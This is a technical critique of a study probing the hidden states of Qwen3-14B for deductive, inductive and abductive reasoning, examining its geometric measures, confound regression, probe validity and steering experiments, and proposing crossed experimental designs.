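Sahoo and colleagues report hull contamination below 1.5 per cent, but they used a nearest-neighbour approximation instead of computing hulls. To decide whether a question lies "inside" the deductive group, for example, they find the distance from its hidden state to the 25th-nearest deductive point. The question counts as inside if this distance is no greater than the 90th percentile of distances within the deductive group. They do not say whether those within-group distances are measured to each point's 25th neighbour or between all pairs of points.

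The rule can wrongly count points as inside or outside the hull. A point just beyond the edge of a dense cluster is outside the hull but may count as inside. If one group forms a large ring around the other, the hulls overlap and the groups are not linearly separable, but contamination could be zero because the points in the centre are far from the ring. Low contamination therefore doesn't imply linear separability, and a linear probe can be perfect even when there is a little contamination.

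Still, the neighbour rule is more informative than exact hulls would have been, because with random labels it would count about 90 per cent or more of the points from the other groups as inside. The reported figure shows that very few hidden states of one type lie among those of another at layer 32, though any consistent difference between the three sources could produce this result.

### The separation ratio depends on the number of dimensions

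The separation ratio compares the distance between two groups' centres with the size of the groups:

separation ratio = (distance between the centres) / (average of the two mean radii)

A group's centre is the average of its points, and its mean radius is their average distance from that centre. Sahoo and colleagues report that the ratio exceeds 1.0 for every pair of reasoning types. The same ratio means very different things in different numbers of dimensions, so 1 is not a natural threshold.

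Two round Gaussian clouds in a plane, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, have a mean radius of about 1.25, so a ratio of 0.6 puts their centres 0.75 apart. The clouds overlap heavily, and even the best straight border puts about 35 per cent of the points on the wrong side.

In 100 dimensions, a point's squared distance from its centre is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each. The mean radius is therefore about √100 = 10, and a ratio of 0.6 puts the centres 6 apart. The best border is halfway between them, 3 units from each. About 0.13 per cent of points cross it, because a point does so only if it lies more than 3 standard deviations from its own centre in the direction of the other. Its position in the other 99 directions makes no difference. A classifier using this border would be about 99.87 per cent accurate. Adding dimensions increases the radius but doesn't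 change the overlap if the centres stay the same distance apart.

A ratio below 1 can thus accompany almost perfect separation, while in a plane a ratio of exactly 1 would still give an error rate of about 26 per cent. A better baseline is the ratio that random labels would give. The centre of a random group of n points is typically about the radius divided by √n away from the overall centre, so for groups the size of these three, the ratio between two random groups would be about 0.1. The observed ratios are at least ten times that. Like low contamination, this confirms that the groups differ in position but does not show why.

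### "Curvature" that is not about bending

For the curvature measure, Sahoo and colleagues take each point's 25 nearest neighbours and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which this small patch of points varies most. The squares of the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the amount of variation along each direction, starting with the largest. The formula is

curvature = 1 − σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

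This is the share of the variation that lies outside the main direction. It is zero for points on a straight line, as a measure of curvature should be, but it is not zero for flat shapes with more dimensions. If a flat patch varies equally in m directions, each direction has 1/m of the variation, so the formula gives 1 − 1/m. That is 0.5 for a flat disc and 0.95 for a flat 20-dimensional patch.

Real bending has a much smaller effect. If the patch is first centred on its average, as usual, the formula gives about 0.04 for points spaced evenly along a quarter of a circle and about 0.16 for a half circle. The flat disc scores about three times as high as the half circle.

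A patch of 25 points can extend in at most 24 dimensions, and in such a small sample one direction will by chance have a disproportionate share of the variation. Both effects lower the score for high-dimensional groups, but the score should still tend to rise with dimension. Sahoo and colleagues find that the distribution of curvature differs between the three types. Since they had already found different intrinsic dimensions, the curvature result adds little evidence, and almost none about whether the groups bend.

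### An earlier link between dimension and reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues cite *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), as an example of the geometric approach to reasoning. That paper also reports an "intrinsic dimension", but it is a different quantity, calculated from the attention weights within a single prompt.

For each token, an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel within a layer) outputs a weighted average of vectors from that token and the ones before it, so the output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. If only five tokens have non-zero weight, the hull has at most five corners and at most four dimensions. Cosentino and Shekkizhar call the number of attention weights above 0.1 the intrinsic dimension. They argue that a higher count, which means that more tokens substantially influence the output, lets the next part of the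 layer represent more complicated functions.

They tested the idea on about 300 questions from GSM8K-Zero, a set of maths word problems, that Llama 3 models had answered incorrectly. They added one to ten worked examples before each question and asked it again. The more the count rose at the last layer, the more often the new answer was correct. An increase at the first layer was not informative, because adding any text raised the count there. When they added random tokens instead of worked examples, the count at the last layer rose only a little or fell, and about 40 per cent of the answers were correct.

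The random tokens control for prompt length, but the result is still a correlation. A relevant example could attract more attention and help the model answer, without the wider spread of attention causing the improvement. The experiment also did not compare types of reasoning. Its "dimension" counts influential tokens in one prompt, while TwoNN describes how hundreds of prompts differ, so neither result can confirm the other.

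### Separability that rises and falls during a computation

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) ask questions in a single format and track the hidden states while the model writes out its reasoning, instead of measuring them once at the end of the prompt. Each choice avoids a weakness of the measurements on Qwen3-14B.

The researchers gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a model with about 8 billion parameters, 256 logical expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "xor" (true when exactly one of its two parts is true). Each expression is a tree of 31 small calculations, called nodes, with the result of one node feeding into the next. The model worked through the nodes in a fixed order and layout, and got all 31 right in 98 per cent of the expressions. For a given node, they divided the 256 hidden states into those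 where the node's correct value was true and those where it was false. They then measured how separable the two groups were at each stage of the written solution.

With so few points in thousands of dimensions, the two groups are always likely to be separable. Chun and colleagues therefore measured manifold capacity, which depends on how many dimensions the separation needs. Imagine projecting the points onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, and call N* the number of dimensions at which a flat boundary through the origin can typically still separate the two groups. The capacity is then

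α = 2 / N*

where 2 is the number of groups. If the labels were random and the points in general position, N* would average half the number of points. For 256 points that is 128 dimensions, a capacity of about 0.016. If the groups are well organised, 20 random dimensions might be enough, and the capacity would be 0.1.

Chun and colleagues compute N* without training a classifier. They reverse the sign of every point in one group. A boundary through the origin separates the original groups exactly when all the resulting points lie on one side of it. These points span a cone, and N* is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector after projection onto that cone. The closer the points are in direction, the narrower the cone and the smaller N*.

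The capacity for each node rose shortly before the model wrote that node's result, fell quickly afterwards, and rose again by a smaller amount when the model needed the result for a later node. The first rise began in the middle layers and spread to the others. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in a task where Ministral had to decide whether a person described in a short paragraph met a list of conditions, such as a minimum age and income.

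Linear probe accuracy also peaked during the calculation, but it stayed above 90 per cent while the model worked on the next two nodes, even though the capacity had by then fallen almost to its random baseline. The two measures can diverge because a trained probe can find one direction that carries the answer even if the hidden states vary much more in other directions. A random projection would usually lose such a weak signal. Chun and colleagues describe this as the difference between retaining information and having it ready for use.

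The first peak could simply reflect preparation to write the answer, because the hidden state has to distinguish "true" from "false" just before the model writes either word. The second peak is better evidence of computation. Chun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the model to write asterisks instead of the logic for each step. The capacity for the earlier results still rose when the model needed them, even though it was not about to write them. But this shows only that the rise coincides with the calculation, because the experiment did not test whether removing the separation makes the calculation fail.

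They also compared the directions that separated true from false. When the model reused earlier results, it represented the left-hand input to a calculation along one direction and the right-hand input along another, regardless of where the calculation was in the tree. This suggests that the model applies one general procedure to every node, although the nodes' hidden states differ in other ways. TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of around 10 throughout the written solution, with no large changes between steps.

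Both tasks are deductive, so the results do not show whether induction or abduction would look different. They show that separability can change within a few words, and that a probe can detect information the model is not using. The differences that Sahoo and colleagues found at the end of the prompt may also be information that the model does not use.

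## Does the separation come from the format of the test questions?

Sahoo and colleagues analyse the hidden states in four stages. In the last stage they use regression to remove "format", and the probe's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to about 33.5 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. They conclude that format explains the whole separation. They may well be right, but the regression cannot show it, because accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a separate module for each type of reasoning.

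### Source and option count

The analysis starts with a probe that predicts which benchmark a question came from. It also scores 100 per cent, because each benchmark supplied all the questions of one type, so this probe separates the same three groups as the probe for reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that researchers always report accuracy for source alongside accuracy for type, and treat equal scores as a warning. But the comparison is informative only if some source contains more than one type, since otherwise the two scores will be equal whatever the model represents.

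They then tried to predict the reasoning type from the number of answer options alone. They report an accuracy of 33.3 per cent, which they say confirms that option count is an easy cue to exploit. But 33.3 per cent is chance. All 250 questions with two options are abductive, so a classifier can get all of them right. The 500 questions with four options are half deductive and half inductive, so a classifier that labels them all deductive, or all inductive, gets 250 right. The total is 500 out of 750, or 66.7 per cent, which supports their argument better than the figure they report. A score of 33.3 per cent would make sense if the option count had been the same for every question in the analysis, perhaps through a coding error.

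LogiQA and ARC questions both have four options, so a probe can't use option count to tell them apart. A probe trained on only the 500 questions from these two datasets still separated them almost perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject. Those differences are certainly large, but a model that represented deduction and induction separately would give the same result. This stage shows that option count is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out any of the others.

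### Regressing out the source

The last stage is residualisation, which removes the part of the hidden states that suspected confounds can predict. Sahoo and colleagues describe each question by five numbers. Three indicate which benchmark it came from (1 for that benchmark, 0 for the other two), and the remaining two are the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They fit a regression for each of the 5,120 numbers in the layer 32 hidden state, finding the weighted sum of the five that best predicts it. They then subtract the predictions and train a new probe on the residuals.

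Suppose a hidden state were a single number, with values of 9, 10 and 11 for three deductive questions, 19, 20 and 21 for three inductive ones, and 29, 30 and 31 for three abductive ones. A probe could separate the types perfectly. If each type came from its own source, the best prediction from source alone would be that source's average, which is 10, 20 or 30. Subtracting the averages leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 for all three types, so a probe could not separate them. This would happen whether the averages differed because of vocabulary or because of reasoning.

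Response length is also an odd measure of format. The model writes its response after the point where the researchers record the hidden state, and types of reasoning that take more steps would tend to produce longer responses. Removing length could therefore remove information about the reasoning. The regression leaves out question length, which is more clearly a matter of format.

### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

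The same thing happens with 5,120 numbers. In a least-squares regression with an indicator for each source, the residuals for each source average to zero. If they did not, adjusting the constant for that source would improve the predictions. Because source and reasoning type coincide, the residuals for each type also average to zero.

A linear probe gives a residual r the scores Wr + b. Because the average r is zero for every type, the average scores are b for every type, whatever W is. Logistic loss is convex in the scores, which means that the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average scores (Jensen's inequality). So for any W,

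average loss with scores Wr + b ≥ average loss with scores b

A probe with W = 0 is therefore at least as good as any other, and L2 regularisation makes every other W strictly worse. The best probe ignores the hidden state and gives every question the same scores, so with equal numbers of each type it is right a third of the time. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves more generally that all the classes have the same mean if and only if no linear classifier can beat a constant one under any convex loss.

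After exact residualisation, each group's mean is the origin, so the convex hulls of all three groups contain it and the groups are not linearly separable. The regression forces the points in each group to sum to zero, so they are no longer in general position and Cover's theorem does not apply.

Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so removes slightly less than the full difference between the averages. With 250 questions per source and a penalty of 1, a common default, at most about 0.4 per cent of the difference would remain. Their reported accuracy of 33.5 per cent on 750 questions fits this account, because it amounts to about 251 correct answers, one more than a classifier would get by giving every question the same label.

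The proof applies to the questions used to fit the regression, while the reported accuracy is for questions held out from the probe's training. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, a study of brain scans, compares two ways of combining confound regression with cross-validation. Neither would preserve a difference between the types. If researchers fit the regression only to the training folds, the types have exactly equal averages in those folds, so the probe is constant and also scores a third on the test fold. If they fit it to all the data, the residuals of each type add up to zero across the five folds. Any small imbalance in the training folds is then reversed in the test fold, so a probe that learns the imbalance will tend to do worse than chance.

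Suppose Qwen3-14B had three reasoning modules, each adding its own vector to the last token's hidden state. The hidden state for every deductive question would contain the deduction vector, so that vector would be part of the LogiQA average, and the regression would subtract it. Accuracy would fall to chance, just as it would with no modules. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the type of reasoning from the source of the question, and its result is not evidence for either explanation. The stronger argument for the format explanation is still that if a probe detected reasoning, its output should have differed from some of the ARC labels.

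### Removing less than the source

Sahoo and colleagues partly concede the problem, writing that a regression that includes source can explain nearly all the variance and may remove "genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest controlling only for option count and response length, but leave this for future work.

The milder analysis would probably leave the types easy to separate. Removing option count subtracts the αNLI average from the αNLI questions and the combined average of LogiQA and ARC from the others. The αNLI residuals then average zero, and the LogiQA and ARC averages lie at equal distances on opposite sides. This doesn't change the difference between LogiQA and ARC, which a probe could already tell apart almost perfectly. A linear probe with three scores can also identify a middle group. For example, if the scores are −x, 1 and x, the middle label wins whenever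 x is between −1 and 1. Accuracy would therefore stay well above chance unless response length accounts for most of the remaining difference. But that would not be evidence of separate reasoning either, because the questions would still differ in vocabulary and topic.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasing one of two associated attributes causes problems even when the association is imperfect. In one experiment, the attributes were a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. After the linear information about the tube was removed from a model's representation of the images, classifiers got worse at diagnosing the collapsed lung, yet classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing the tube's effect separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost performance,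 but this method needs patients with every combination of diagnosis and tube status. The Qwen3-14B study has only three of the nine possible combinations of source and type, so no similar correction is possible there.

### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how much a probe's training data affects what the probe detects. Each experiment had a target, which the probe was supposed to detect, and a nuisance, which correlated with the target. In restaurant reviews, the target was the customer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. Two more experiments used the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the target. The nuisance was negation ("not", "never") in one and first-person wording in the other.

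You can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether it also responds to the nuisance. Suppose a probe is meant to detect good service in reviews, and food quality is the nuisance. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. One probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N, so the second gives 0 or 0.5 for bad service and 1 or 1.5 for good service. Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, but only the second probe's score changes with food quality.

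Klein trained many probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the property being probed (the target) and another property (the nuisance) agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of texts meant to differ only in the nuisance. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting the remarks about food moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the average gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, even though these probes were equally accurate by a statistical test. Changing the gender in a biography moved the occupation score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap. Across the experiments, more accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the nuisance and sometimes less.

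Training on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated worked best. The average shift then fell to at most 8 per cent of the gap for the best probes in three of the four experiments. In the restaurant reviews it ranged from 2 to 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The first-person experiment is especially informative because probes came to depend on first-person wording when the training sample linked it to sentiment, even though the two are almost unrelated in real reviews. Language models wrote most of the edits and checked all of them, so some edits may have changed more than the nuisance, but the effect of the training data is large and consistent.

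One in ten of the reviews Klein used broke the correlation between target and nuisance, but the probe on Qwen3-14B had no such counterexamples. Klein also found that testing probes only on examples where target and nuisance disagree helps identify those less sensitive to the nuisance. Sahoo and colleagues could not have run that test, because their dataset has no deductive questions in the αNLI format and no abductive questions from LogiQA.

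### The prompt around the question

Results can also depend on the wording around a question. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for whether a model's hidden states encode that it is being tested. Such a probe is the average hidden state under prompts that announce a test minus the average under prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, kept the task text identical, and tried all 36 pairings in ten models.

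Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For directions from different pairs of prompts, the cosine was about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was positive for 21 pairs of prompts and negative for 15, so the choice of prompts also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests.

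All the prompts in the Qwen3-14B study used one template, so differences in the surrounding instructions cannot explain the separation. But the probe's directions might not carry over to another template. About 27 per cent of the variance in Noël's directions was common to all the prompts, so a shared component can exist, but researchers need several prompts to find it.

Noël also trained a classifier on only the word counts of the questions that researchers use to score these probes. Given one question from the "test" class and one from the "ordinary use" class, it ranked them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. A word-count classifier would be a useful baseline for reasoning types too, and it takes little compute. It would probably do very well on LogiQA, ARC and αNLI. If a hidden-state probe did equally well on the same questions, that would be weak evidence that the model represents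 anything beyond the words.

### Training on some formats and testing on others

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the format of prompts from their purpose in a study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe was trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions labelled "test" and casual user requests labelled "ordinary use". An AI model rewrote some of the user requests as benchmark questions, and the probe labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced this error rate to 7.2 per cent.

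The improvement suggests that the hidden states contain information about purpose as well as format. But each of the four combinations came from its own source or rewriting process, and the test questions came from the same four groups as the training questions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate any two of the four group averages from the other two. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the four groups and attach the right label to each.

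A stricter test, which neuroscientists call cross-condition generalisation, leaves some combinations of reasoning type and format out of training. Zeng and Wang (2026) apply it to language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The table shows why it is stricter, using made-up average hidden states of three numbers each for two types of reasoning in two formats.

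| Group of questions | Same direction in both formats | Different direction in each format |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive, passage | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Abductive, passage | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Deductive, story | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Abductive, story | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

A probe trained on all four groups can classify every question correctly in either arrangement. In the left column it can label a question abductive if the first number is above 0.5, and in the right column if the first and third numbers add up to more than 0.5. But a probe trained only on passages can learn to use only the first number, because the passages differ only in that number. It classifies every story correctly in the left column, but in the right column it labels them all deductive and gets half of them wrong.

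Zeng and Wang also use a parallelism score, which measures whether the direction from one class to another is the same in every condition. In the left column of the table, the direction from deductive to abductive is (1, 0, 0) for both passages and stories, so the cosine between the two formats is 1. In the right column, it is (1, 0, 0) for passages and (0, 0, 1) for stories, so the cosine is 0. Zeng and Wang applied both measures to a game in which a hidden rule sometimes reversed every correct answer. In sessions where a model worked out the reversal from a single mistake, its hidden states tended to have structure like that in the left column.

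### Three questions from one set of statements

To run this test on types of reasoning, researchers need questions of every type in every format. They could model these questions on the beans example.

Computer programs are a ready source of questions for all three types of reasoning. *Absolute Zero* (2025), which describes a way to train a model on problems it generates itself, treats a program as the rule, its input as the case and its output as the result. In deduction the model predicts the output, in abduction it looks for an input that would give a known output, and in induction it writes a program that fits several input-output pairs. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) uses the same scheme. If the program squares numbers, the model is given the program and 3 and must predict the output in deduction, or the program and 9 and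 must find a possible input in abduction. In induction it is given pairs such as 2 and 4, or 3 and 9, and must write the program. Running the program checks the answers automatically.

An abductive question needs a program that gives the same output for several inputs, as squaring does for 3 and −3. If the program instead doubles a number and adds 1, an output of 7 means that the input must have been 3. Finding the input is a deduction, even though the scheme calls it abduction.

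Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, built matched questions in ordinary English. They wrote 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", and put each set into eight patterns of premises. This gave 216 abductive questions and 216 deductive ones, all with three answer options. There are no inductive questions, so those would have to be added.

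A crossed experiment could be no larger than the one on Qwen3-14B. Suppose researchers write 60 triples of rule, case and result, ten on each of six topics. They turn each triple into a deductive, an inductive and an abductive question, and write each question in four formats, such as a list of statements, a dialogue, a story and a table. That makes 60 × 3 × 4 = 720 questions. They train a probe on three formats and five topics (450 questions) and test it on the remaining format and topic (30 questions). Repeating this for all 24 combinations of format and topic tests every question once.

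Format and topic alone would not predict the reasoning type, because each combination of the two contains equal numbers of all three types. A probe that did well under ordinary cross-validation but scored about a third, which is chance level, on new formats and topics would have learned cues that do not carry over to them. To test whether a probe's score could be due to chance, researchers could shuffle the three labels within each triple, using the same shuffle in all four formats. They should also train and test a classifier that uses word counts on the same split of questions.

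In this design, regressing out format would not change the differences between the three reasoning types. Each format contains the types in equal numbers, so subtracting the format's average shifts all three by the same amount.

### The question is part of the type

Even in a crossed design, a probe could detect cues to the reasoning type in every format, because the type depends partly on what a question gives and what it asks for. The premises of an inductive question do not include the rule it asks for, so they might not contain the word "all". A deductive question about the beans asks for their colour, while an abductive one asks where they came from.

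Careful writing can remove some of these differences in wording. Inductive questions could include an irrelevant rule about another bag, so that "all" appears in every question. Researchers could also reverse the rule to give deductive and abductive questions the same conclusion and almost the same words. Concluding that the beans came from the bag takes abduction if the premises are "all the beans from this bag are white" and "these beans are white". If the first premise is instead "all the white beans are from this bag", the same conclusion follows deductively.

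Abe and colleagues use the same eight patterns of premises for abductive and deductive questions. The instructions determine the type by asking for either the most plausible hypothesis or a valid conclusion. For example, if everything in the bag was white and these balls are white, the correct abductive answer is that the balls were in the bag, while the correct deductive answer is that neither conclusion follows. A probe could therefore tell the two types apart by the instructions alone.

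Two questions that call for different kinds of reasoning must differ somewhere in the prompt, but researchers can change which part differs. They could train a probe on pairs of questions that differ in the direction of the rule and test it on pairs that differ in the instructions. If the probe succeeded, it could not be relying on either cue alone.

Differences in difficulty would still need checking. Without worked examples, GPT-4 answered 72 per cent of Abe and colleagues' deductive questions correctly but only 42 per cent of the abductive ones, so a probe might detect the model's uncertainty rather than the type of reasoning. Keeping only the questions answered correctly, as Sahoo and colleagues did for their geometric measures, could make the groups less well matched, because it would remove different patterns of premises from each type.

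Passing all these tests would still not show how the model solves a question. *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of questions with images, labels Sudoku abductive because people often guess a number and check whether it works, but acknowledges that deduction can also solve the puzzle. *AbductionBench* (2026) divides its tasks into choosing a hypothesis and generating one, and notes that these terms describe inputs and outputs, "not stages of the model's internal computation".

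### One puzzle that needs all three types

Researchers could avoid having to match three sets of questions by using one kind of puzzle that involves all three types of reasoning. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces such a puzzle, TranSGrid. The solver sees two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. A move can shift a row or column, swap it with its neighbour, or rotate a block of four cells.

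Qi and colleagues assign each type of reasoning a role and a measure of difficulty. Deduction is tracking the board after each move, measured by the number of moves in a reference solution. Induction is learning from examples how certain combinations of moves partly cancel out, measured by the number of such combinations in the solution. Abduction is working out which moves could have produced the final board, measured by how far the number of moves exceeds what the visible change would suggest.

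Every puzzle has the same layout and vocabulary, which removes the most obvious confounds in the Qwen3-14B study. But the three measures are not independent. Longer solutions raise the deductive measure and allow more combinations of moves. Those combinations change few cells, which raises the abductive measure. Among puzzles with solutions of the same length, the abductive measure depends only on how many cells differ between the two boards, so a probe could predict it by counting those cells.

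The experiments have a similar problem. Qi and colleagues trained seven small models from scratch. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 55 per cent of the puzzles. It solved 78 per cent of a version in which the moves hardly interacted, a change that Qi and colleagues interpret as reducing the need for induction. It solved 65 per cent when given all but the last move of the solution, which they interpret as reducing the need for abduction. But supplying only one move also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

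The boards would be more useful for building matched questions. A deductive question could give a starting board and the moves, and ask for the final board. An abductive question could give the starting and final boards and ask which moves might have been made. Asking for the starting board instead would not be a good test of abduction, because every move is reversible and the answer can be deduced from the final board and the moves. An inductive question could give several pairs of boards and ask for one sequence of moves that explains them all. The abductive and inductive questions would differ only in the number of examples, and *Absolute Zero* would classify both as induction, since each asks for the procedure that connects an input to an output.

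## Does the model use the directions that a probe finds?

Even on perfectly matched questions, an accurate probe would show only that Qwen3-14B encodes the type of reasoning. The model might never use that information. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the later layers compute the answer from a alone. If b is 1 for abductive questions and 0 for all others, a probe can read the type from b without error, but changing b would not affect the answer. Unused information like b can persist because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

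### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the common inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. On their definition, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. Decoding tests only whether the state carries the information.

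Their main example is the primary visual cortex, which represents the orientation of lines. Its cells form columns according to the orientation they respond to, on a scale of about 2 millimetres in humans. A typical scan measures blocks of tissue more than 2 millimetres across, too coarse to resolve the columns. Yet classifiers can tell from such scans which way a striped pattern is tilted. They might rely on uneven sampling of the columns, large-scale biases in how the region maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. So even where the brain uses orientation, the classifier may rely on a different signal.

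Researchers can read a language model's hidden states exactly, so blurred measurements are not a concern. But Ritchie and colleagues also point out that a linear classifier has a good chance of finding any information that distinguishes the conditions. This is harmless for some purposes. An engineer who decodes brain activity to move a prosthetic limb needs only a reliable signal, as does a developer who wants to monitor a model for abductive reasoning. Changing how the model reasons, however, requires a direction that the model uses.

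### Steering and random directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a vector along that direction to the hidden states while the model generates text. If the direction controls abductive reasoning, adding the vector should make the model reason more abductively, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

Any large change to the hidden state can alter an answer, so researchers compare the effect of steering along the tested direction with that of adding random vectors of the same length. In 5,120 dimensions, a random vector typically moves the hidden state along the tested direction by only about 1/√5,120, or 1.4 per cent, of the vector's length. If the model uses the tested direction, steering along it should therefore have a much larger effect than steering at random.

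Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) got a clear result of this kind in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For example, they gave the model the words "Paris is part of", subtracted a vector for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris", and added one for "part of Germany". They counted the intervention as a success if the model then rated Germany more probable than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such interventions succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length.

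They also tested Qwen3-14B, the model used in the study of reasoning types. They first used their vectors to decode each item's category, then to steer the model towards another category.

| Subject | Category decoded correctly | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 55% |
| Organisations | 90% | 46% |
| Persons | 85% | 25% |
| Organisms | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 58% | 12% |

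For organisms, the vectors usually identified the right category but rarely changed the model's answer. Sakata and colleagues conclude that information can be decodable from a model without having a causal role in its answers. They saw this most often in Qwen3-14B.

### Steering between types of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues built their steering vectors from the average hidden state μ of each reasoning type at layer 32. To push from a source type s towards a target type t, they used the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1:

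v = (μₜ − μₛ) / ‖μₜ − μₛ‖

The researchers added αv to the hidden state of every token while the model wrote its answer, where α sets the strength. They tried 15 values of α on five questions that the model had got wrong, and measured coherence by the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. They then chose the largest α that kept coherence above an automatically set threshold, which may not be the α that best changes the model's reasoning.

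Sahoo and colleagues had a language model judge which type of reasoning each wrong answer used. The most common type became the source, and the target was the most common other type among correct answers. They then steered the tested model on up to 15 questions it had got wrong and counted how many it now got right. The targeted vector corrected 40.0 per cent, and 20 random vectors corrected 31.7 per cent on average. Those percentages fit 6 out of 15 for the targeted vector and 95 out of 300 for the random ones, a difference of about one question in 15.

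Five of the 20 random vectors apparently did at least as well as the targeted one. The p-value counts the targeted vector along with them:

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/21, or 0.048. The targeted vector had to beat all 20 random ones for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because a single tie would raise p to 0.095.

That standard is hard to meet with only 15 questions. If random vectors corrected every question at the same rate, the best of 20 would typically correct eight, so the targeted vector would need to correct nine. A vector with a true success rate of 50 per cent would pass the test only about 30 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 60 per cent slightly more than half the time. The result is therefore compatible with either no effect or quite a large one.

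Recovered accuracy does not measure reasoning type, and testing more questions would not fix that. If the model makes a mistake while reasoning deductively about a LogiQA question, a vector could switch it completely to abduction and still leave the answer wrong. A disturbance unrelated to reasoning can also correct mistakes. In αNLI, which has two options, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. With four options, a random change does so one time in three. A better measure would be how often the written reasoning shifted to the target type, but Sahoo and colleagues' results table gives no rates for this, only the word "comparable" for both targeted and random vectors.

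The vector has the same confound as the probe, because the difference between the deductive and abductive averages is also a difference between LogiQA and αNLI. If the vector had worked, it might have done so by making a logic passage look more like a short story.

Taking the difference between averages may also be a poor way to find a direction that the model uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues found that vectors made from simple averages steered successfully only 16 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for their own method, which estimates how the model maps an item to its category. Layer 32 is also late in the model, so steering there can affect only the eight layers that remain. Sahoo and colleagues found larger effects when they steered at earlier layers, although random vectors had comparable effects there. Other vectors might work better, and Wang and Lei reported gains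 from steering with theirs.

### Adding two vectors at once

In another experiment, Sahoo and colleagues added together two steering vectors, each pointing towards a different type of reasoning. They scored how strongly each output showed each type, and counted an output as collapsed if its highest score fell below the 10th percentile for ordinary outputs. All the outputs collapsed, both with the targeted pair of vectors and with ten random pairs. They attribute this to the size of the combined vector rather than its direction.

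The way they chose the strength, α, made collapse likely. They tried 15 strengths, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a 200-fold range, so each was about 1.46 times the one before. Because α was the largest strength that passed the coherence test, 1.46α must have failed, unless α was the largest they tried. Two random vectors of length 1 are almost at right angles, so their sum has a length of about √2, or 1.41. A random pair therefore pushed the hidden state by about 1.41α, almost as far as the strength that had failed.

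Once every output collapses in both conditions, the experiment cannot show a difference between them. Halving each vector's strength would have kept the combined magnitude of a random pair to about 0.71α. The outputs would then probably have stayed coherent enough to show whether the targeted pair had a distinctive effect.

### What the written solutions show

Sahoo and colleagues also asked whether the model's written reasoning matched the intended type. They wrote a short description of each type. The deductive one mentions strict logical steps and syllogisms, the inductive one mentions patterns and generalisation, and the abductive one mentions competing explanations. They used the model's last-layer hidden states to convert the descriptions and the model's solutions into vectors, then assigned each solution to the description with the highest cosine similarity.

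The assigned type matched the question's label 42.5 per cent of the time, where chance would give 33.3 per cent. Sahoo and colleagues call this "near random". The gap is small, but it is very unlikely to be luck. With 750 solutions, the standard error of a chance score is

√(⅓ × ⅔ / 750) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so the result is about 5.3 standard errors above chance. If they used only the 645 correct solutions, it is about 4.9. In that case the three groups would be unequal, and calling every solution inductive would score 36.3 per cent, but the result would still be about 3.3 standard errors above that.

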